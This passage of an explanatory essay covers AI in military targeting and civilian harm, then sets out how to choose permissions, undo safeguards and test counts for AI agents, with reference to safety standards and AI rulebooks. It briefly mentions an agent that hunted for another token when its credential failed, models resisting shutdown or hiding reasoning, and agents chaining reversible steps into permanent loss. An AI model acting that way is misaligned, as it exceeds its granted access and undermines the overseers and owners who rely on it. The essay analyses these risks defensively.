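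Once a military can identify the right room, it can use a smaller munition that destroys only that room instead of the whole building. Neither precise identification nor smaller munitions are enough alone, but together they make it possible to achieve the same military result with far fewer civilian deaths.

### The case that speed and scale erase the gain

Total civilian deaths depend on the number of strikes as well as the deaths per strike. Suppose better tools reduce the average from two civilian deaths per strike to one, but also let a military carry out 300 strikes instead of 100. The total rises from 200 to 300.

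Faster targeting can also leave less time for checking. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told MyJoyOnline that prioritizing speed and scale leaves "very little time for meaningful verification of targets". This is made worse because people pay less attention when they approve many requests in a row. The officers in the Lavender investigation also said that a ready supply of targets encouraged the use of cheap, less accurate bombs. In that account, automated identification led to broader actions rather than narrower ones.

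Shabibi examined Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017, and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This casts doubt on claims that AI had already made strikes safer, but it doesn't show that AI caused the increase. The number of strikes, the rules for approving them and the fighting can change at the same time, and the records of which strikes used the algorithms are classified.

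Supporters of precision can reply that extra strikes may shorten a war or replace artillery that would have killed more people. Judging the tools therefore requires comparing total civilian deaths with and without them for the same military result, but no published data allow this. Still, the sceptics explain better why technical improvement isn't enough. Commanders still decide how many civilian deaths to accept, however good the classifier is, and a military can use the time saved either to check targets or to attack more of them.

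### What data would decide it

A useful record for each strike would include whether AI helped to find, identify or prioritize the target, what confidence it reported, and how old its evidence was. It would also include the review time, the munition, and the expected and actual civilian harm. Researchers would also need records of the targets that reviewers rejected and the strikes that crews aborted, because otherwise they would see only the mistakes that nobody caught. Independent investigators would have to check the deaths on the ground.

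Comparing strikes with and without AI would take a large sample. If 2% of strikes hit the wrong target and AI halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 strikes of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to compare similar targets, since a military may use AI most when it is in a hurry. Recent wars have involved enough strikes, but records of which ones used AI may not exist. A US military spokesperson told Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, that the military can't tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that the Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm. Reporting under such a plan could include a field for AI use.

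Militaries can test how well people review targets without carrying out any strikes. They could add known schools and clinics to a practice target list under old military labels, then measure how many the reviewers catch with and without AI, at 20 seconds per target and at 20 minutes.

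## Setting permissions and required reliability for a deployment

How much testing a system needs before an operator lets it act depends on what it can damage and whether anyone can repair the damage. The threshold formula converts these factors into a number of tests.

### From a threshold to a number of trials

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a mistake. If its true error rate is e, the chance of this is (1 − e)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when e is about 3/n, so the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n.

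An agent with a threshold of t can afford to be wrong in a share 1 − t of its actions, so it needs about 3/(1 − t) clean trials. In terms of the loss L from a wrong action and the gain B from a right one, this is

n ≈ 3(1 + L/B)

This tests whether the agent's actions at least break even on average, not whether each one is worth taking.

In the earlier example, an agent deletes unused storage volumes. A correct deletion saves $1, and a wrong one loses $10,000. Where an undo is available, it reverses 99% of wrong deletions at $2 each. We now assume that the $10,000 loss applies when the agent's credential covers the whole account, and that a wrong deletion loses $100 when the credential covers only test volumes.

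| Set-up | Average loss from a wrong deletion | Acceptable error rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad access, no undo | $10,000 | 1 in 10,001 | about 30,000 |
| Broad access with undo | $101.98 | 1 in 103 | about 310 |
| Narrow access, no undo | $100 | 1 in 101 | about 300 |
| Narrow access with undo | $2.98 | 1 in 4 | about 12 |

If an engineer earning $100 an hour needs a minute to check each trial, checking 12 trials costs $20 and checking 30,000 costs $50,000. The agent has to make 50,000 correct deletions to earn back the $50,000.

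With both safeguards in place, most of the remaining loss is the cost of reversals. Halving that cost would lower the average loss to $1.99, while raising the success rate of reversals to 99.9% would lower it only to $2.10. With broad access, raising the success rate would have lowered the loss more.

An agent that is reliable enough can still fail the test. One that averages one mistake per 10,001 deletions has only about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a mistake. An agent with a tenth of the permitted error rate has about a 74% chance. If an agent makes one mistake during the test, the operator needs about 47,000 trials in total, instead of 30,000, to show that its error rate is within the same limit.

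### What the trials assume

The most important assumption is that the trials resemble real use. Suppose 1% of volumes belong to a team whose naming convention the agent misreads. A random sample of 12 volumes has an 89% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 310 has a 4% chance. A set of tidy volumes made by an engineer for the test will include none, however large it is.

Only deletions the agent would carry out count as trials. If it deletes one in ten of the volumes it looks at, 30,000 trials require 300,000 volumes. A new model, prompt or tool can change the error rate, so the operator should test again after changing any of them.

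The trials also have to be independent. Zhang and colleagues simulated a system that chooses checks for an agent's actions. They used only one action from each run to set a threshold, because actions in the same run tend to succeed or fail together. A single run that deletes 300 volumes could therefore be much weaker evidence than 300 separate runs.

Scores on public benchmarks are a poor substitute for such trials. *Designing for Doubt* points out that AgentBench, which tests agents in several environments, checks a database task by comparing the final tables with the correct ones. An agent that guesses a record number correctly gets the same score as one that looked it up. Some graders of web agents also give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card number. Operators who want to measure wrong deletions have to count them separately from unfinished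 tasks.

The figures for narrow access assume that the narrower credential doesn't reduce the benefit. If the agent could save only 50 cents per deletion with it, the agent would need about 600 clean trials without an undo, instead of 300. If all the useful work is in production, an agent with a credential only for test volumes would be safe but couldn't do any of that work.

The operator also has to show that the undo works 99% of the time, which takes about 300 successful recovery drills. With narrow access, the operator can run fewer tests overall by showing a lower reliability. Thirty successful drills show that the undo works at least 90% of the time, which raises the average loss to $11.80 and the number of clean trials to about 38, for a total of 68 tests instead of 312. A useful drill deletes a volume without warning anyone, because people have to notice the loss as well as restore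 the data.

The operator can then expand the agent's permissions as evidence accumulates. For example, the operator could grant narrow access after a few dozen tests and production access after a few hundred more on copies of production volumes, with an undo in both cases. Deletions of test volumes count towards production access only if test volumes are as hard to judge as production ones.

### Why testing can't show very low error rates

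The number of trials an operator needs grows in proportion to the possible loss. If a wrong action could lose $1 billion and a right one gains $1, the operator needs about 3 billion trials without an error.

Engineers met this problem in aircraft software, where regulators expect a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing can establish such a rate. By the rule used here, the testing would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take 340 years. Running several separately written versions of the program doesn't help, because engineers would have to show that the versions almost never fail together, which takes just as much testing.

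Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that a system that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length, if engineers know nothing else about it. After 30,000 deletions without a failure, then, the chance of another 30,000 without one would be about half. Other evidence, such as a proof that the program can't issue a certain command, can justify more confidence, but it is hard to say how much more.

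A software agent can run simulated tasks much faster than an aircraft can fly, so 3 billion trials may be possible. But the result would depend on whether the simulation reproduces mistakes that happen once in a billion trials, and only real use can show that.

Confirming even a moderate error rate takes a lot of data when failures differ in severity and so require a more general bound than 3/n. Zhang and colleagues measured the average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, from actions that their system ran unchecked. The true average was 0.0035, but with 40,000 records their method could certify only that it was no higher than 0.014. With four times as many records, the lowest limit it could reliably certify was 0.009.

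### How safety engineers set the required failure rate

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protection, such as a system that shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. Under its main international standard, IEC 61508, engineers estimate how often a hazard would occur without protection and how often people could tolerate it, given the harm. The gap between the two determines how reliable the protection has to be. The standard groups the required reliability into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For protection that acts only occasionally, the levels are as follows.

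| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Clean trials needed to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

With broad access and no undo, the storage agent would need an error rate at the edge of SIL 4, a level engineers try hard to avoid needing. Narrowing its access and adding an undo would lower the requirement to below SIL 1.

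Engineers can require less reliability from a safety system when there is other, independent protection. Suppose the pressure in a boiler would rise dangerously once a year, and people could tolerate an explosion once in 50,000 years. If the shutdown system is the only protection, it must fail no more than once in every 50,000 times it is needed, which is SIL 4. If the boiler also has an independent relief valve that fails once in 100 times, the shutdown system can fail up to once in 500 times, which is SIL 2.

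To apply the same arithmetic to an agent and a second model that checks it, the operator has to know how often the second model misses the mistakes this agent really makes, since the two may share blind spots. If the agent is wrong once in 100 actions and the second model misses one in 100 of those mistakes, one action in 10,000 will be wrong and go uncaught. But collecting 300 real mistakes to test the second model takes about 30,000 agent actions, as many as testing the two together. The operator can reduce this to 300 trials of each by inventing mistakes for the test, but then has to assume that they are as hard to spot as the real ones.

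It is easier to argue that two protections are independent when they work in different ways. For example, a backup that none of the agent's credentials can reach doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about which volumes are in use.

IEC 61511, a related standard for process plants such as refineries, lets engineers count on at most a tenfold reduction in risk from an ordinary control system that wasn't built to the safety standard. An operator could treat an agent the same way, by assuming it will make a dangerous mistake in one of every ten opportunities and relying on permissions, limits and backups for the remaining risk reduction. IEC 61508 also prescribes software development methods for each level, but many of them, such as tracing each requirement to the code that meets it, are hard to apply to a trained model.

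### What current rules ask for

The EU's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring that people can undo the effects of an AI system's actions, but it doesn't go that far. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively, to "disregard, override or reverse the output", and to stop the system safely. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. However, someone can reverse a recommendation to delete data but not the deletion itself if no copy exists, and a stop button is too slow for an action that takes a single request.

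Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no confidence level or error rate. Its most specific check applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. In most uses, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 9 comes closer to setting a measurable level, because it requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, but it lets providers choose the numbers.

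These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act exempts military systems, and an agent that cleans up a company's cloud storage normally wouldn't count as high-risk.

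The developers' own rules cover more kinds of action but are less binding. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, told models to "minimize side effects — especially irreversible ones". Models should prefer steps they can reverse themselves over steps the user would have to reverse. Before an irreversible step, they might make a backup or do a dry run. In one example, a user asks a model to delete old promotional emails, and the model offers to archive them instead.

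OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 because models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), says a model now needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user far more than the request implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms accept. Under this rule, permission to "clean up" wouldn't cover deleting a production database.

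The revision also moved the principle on side effects from the top "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change, but mentions that, according to Claude Opus, it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. Letting people accept risks to their own files makes sense. The change is harder to justify when the harm falls on someone else, such as the customers whose bookings are in the database, although OpenAI's other rules on harm still apply.

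The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec keeps one relevant rule at root level. A model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. If models follow this rule, trials are better evidence of how they will behave in real use. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so an operator can't assume they follow this rule.

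Models should also state an assumption or ask before taking actions where a mistake would be serious. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example in which an agent that pays bills automatically checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, where the user's intent was unclear in a tenth of actions, letting the system ask about those actions reduced harmful runs from 19.1% to 8.4%. Using the same amount of computation for other checks, without questions, left 18.5% of runs harmful. The simulation assumed that a question removes 95% of these mistakes, which is optimistic for a busy user.

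Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to be especially careful about destructive actions. It says that stopping for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. It also asks Claude to consider how severe and reversible a harm would be and how many people it would affect. The threshold formula uses the same factors, but Anthropic sets no numerical threshold and leaves the weighing to Claude's judgment.

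Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (September 2026) concentrates on human control. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that the code bars the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This last rule bears indirectly on irreversible actions, since under it the PocketOS agent should have reported its credential problem instead of looking for another token. None of these reported rules sets a measurable level. Microsoft has put the draft out for public consultation, and Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the company means it to guide model development from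 2027.

An operator who follows all of these rules still has to choose the required error rate. General rules could hardly set a single rate, since the storage agent alone can need anything from 1 in 4 to 1 in 10,001. They could instead require operators to record the rate they chose, the losses they based it on and the test results.

### Guessed costs

Nobody knows exactly how much harm a wrong deletion will do, and the number of trials looks more precise than the guess it is based on. But an operator still has to guess, because any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of deleting wrongly and the harm of failing to delete.

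Rough estimates also seem to be better than none. When Zhang and colleagues halved every one of their system's estimates of how much harm an action could do, the share of harmful runs rose from 7.0% to 18.8%. That share was 25.9% when the system used the same amount of computation but chose checks by the chance of error alone. Underestimating the harm from only the worst actions would probably do more damage than halving every estimate, because the system would check the wrong actions.

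Safeguards make errors in the estimated loss matter less. If the true loss is ten times the estimate, the agent with broad access and no undo needs 300,000 clean trials instead of 30,000, while the agent with both safeguards needs about 39 instead of 12. A hard limit helps even more, because an agent with a $500 wallet can't lose $5,000 of its owner's money, whatever the estimate.

This reply fails when the loss has no agreed value, as with a death, or when one rare disaster accounts for most of the expected harm. In those cases, a small change in an unknowable number can change the answer completely.

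### Careless use of undo

People may take less care once they know they can undo a mistake, and the formula encourages this by allowing more errors when an undo is available. The storage agent is allowed about 100 wrong deletions in a million without an undo, all of them permanent, and about 9,700 with one, of which 97 are never reversed. An operator who uses the whole allowance can therefore test less and automate more, but will have almost as many permanent losses as before.

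The undo can also become less effective if people rely on it and stop checking. If they catch only 95% of wrong deletions, the average loss per wrong deletion rises from $101.98 to $501.90. An agent that just met the old requirement would then lose an average of about $3.90 per deletion.

The best protection is to keep some of the benefit as safety. The operator can limit permanent losses as well as average cost, continue the recovery drills after launch, and withdraw permissions if the success rate drops. If the limit is ten permanent losses per million deletions and undo works 99% of the time, the agent can be wrong in at most one of every 1,000 deletions. Showing this takes about 3,000 trials without an error. But this approach depends on the operator's discipline, and a company under pressure to cut costs may treat every month without a disaster as a reason to run fewer drills.

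### Small steps that add up

An agent can do irreversible damage through steps that are each reversible. Suppose it cuts how long a company keeps backups from 30 days to one, which an engineer can change back in a minute. It then deletes a volume, which an engineer can restore from a backup. Two days later the backup is gone and nobody can restore the volume. *Designing for Doubt* cites a finding by Xie and colleagues that individually safe tool calls can do harm in sequence, because no step checks whether the previous one succeeded.

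Repetition can have the same effect. Even with an undo, a storage agent that only just meets its required error rate has about a 62% chance of permanently destroying at least one live volume over 10,000 deletions.

Operators can limit totals as well as single actions, and check before each step whether someone could still restore the state from before the task began. They should also deny the agent access to the backup settings. They should set the limits in concrete units, such as volumes or dollars, rather than in estimated harm. Zhang and colleagues' budget for estimated harm was sound only if the estimates were never too low, and they were too low for 54% of the actions that the system ran unchecked. The harm from those actions exceeded the smaller of two budgets by 10% and the larger by 2%.

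A cumulative limit works only if someone knows what to count towards it. An agent might give one person a patient's age, another the patient's town and a third the date of an operation. Together these details may identify the patient, even though none does alone. Several agents can also exceed a safe total together while each stays within its own limit.

### Harm from delay

Every trial, question and refusal takes time, and the formula for waiting includes any harm people suffer in the meantime. In the bill-paying example, suppose a late payment incurs a $50 fee and a payment to a fraudster loses $5,000. If the user can say for certain whether the new bank details are genuine, the agent should ask first unless it is more than 99% sure that they are. If the user is asleep and the late fee would be $5,000, the agent should pay once it is more than 50% sure.

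Testing delays deployment, which is another argument for narrow and reversible actions. At 100 trials a day, an agent with broad access and no undo needs 300 days of testing, while one with narrow access and an undo can start work on the first day. Checks also delay legitimate work after launch, as the outside check in *Designing for Doubt* did. The paper notes that researchers have good ways to measure how often models refuse safe requests but no systematic way to measure how often agents go ahead when they shouldn't, so an operator may find it easier to see the harm from too much caution than from too little.

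The approach helps least in a rare emergency with no small action available. Suppose an agent guards a hospital's network, and the only way to stop an intruder is to disconnect everything, including the patient monitors. Nobody can run thousands of realistic trials of such an attack, and waiting could be as dangerous as acting. The hospital can prepare a narrower response beforehand, such as a way to isolate one ward's computers. If it hasn't, someone has to choose between disconnecting everything and waiting, with neither option tested, and the formula can only show which guesses the choice depends on.
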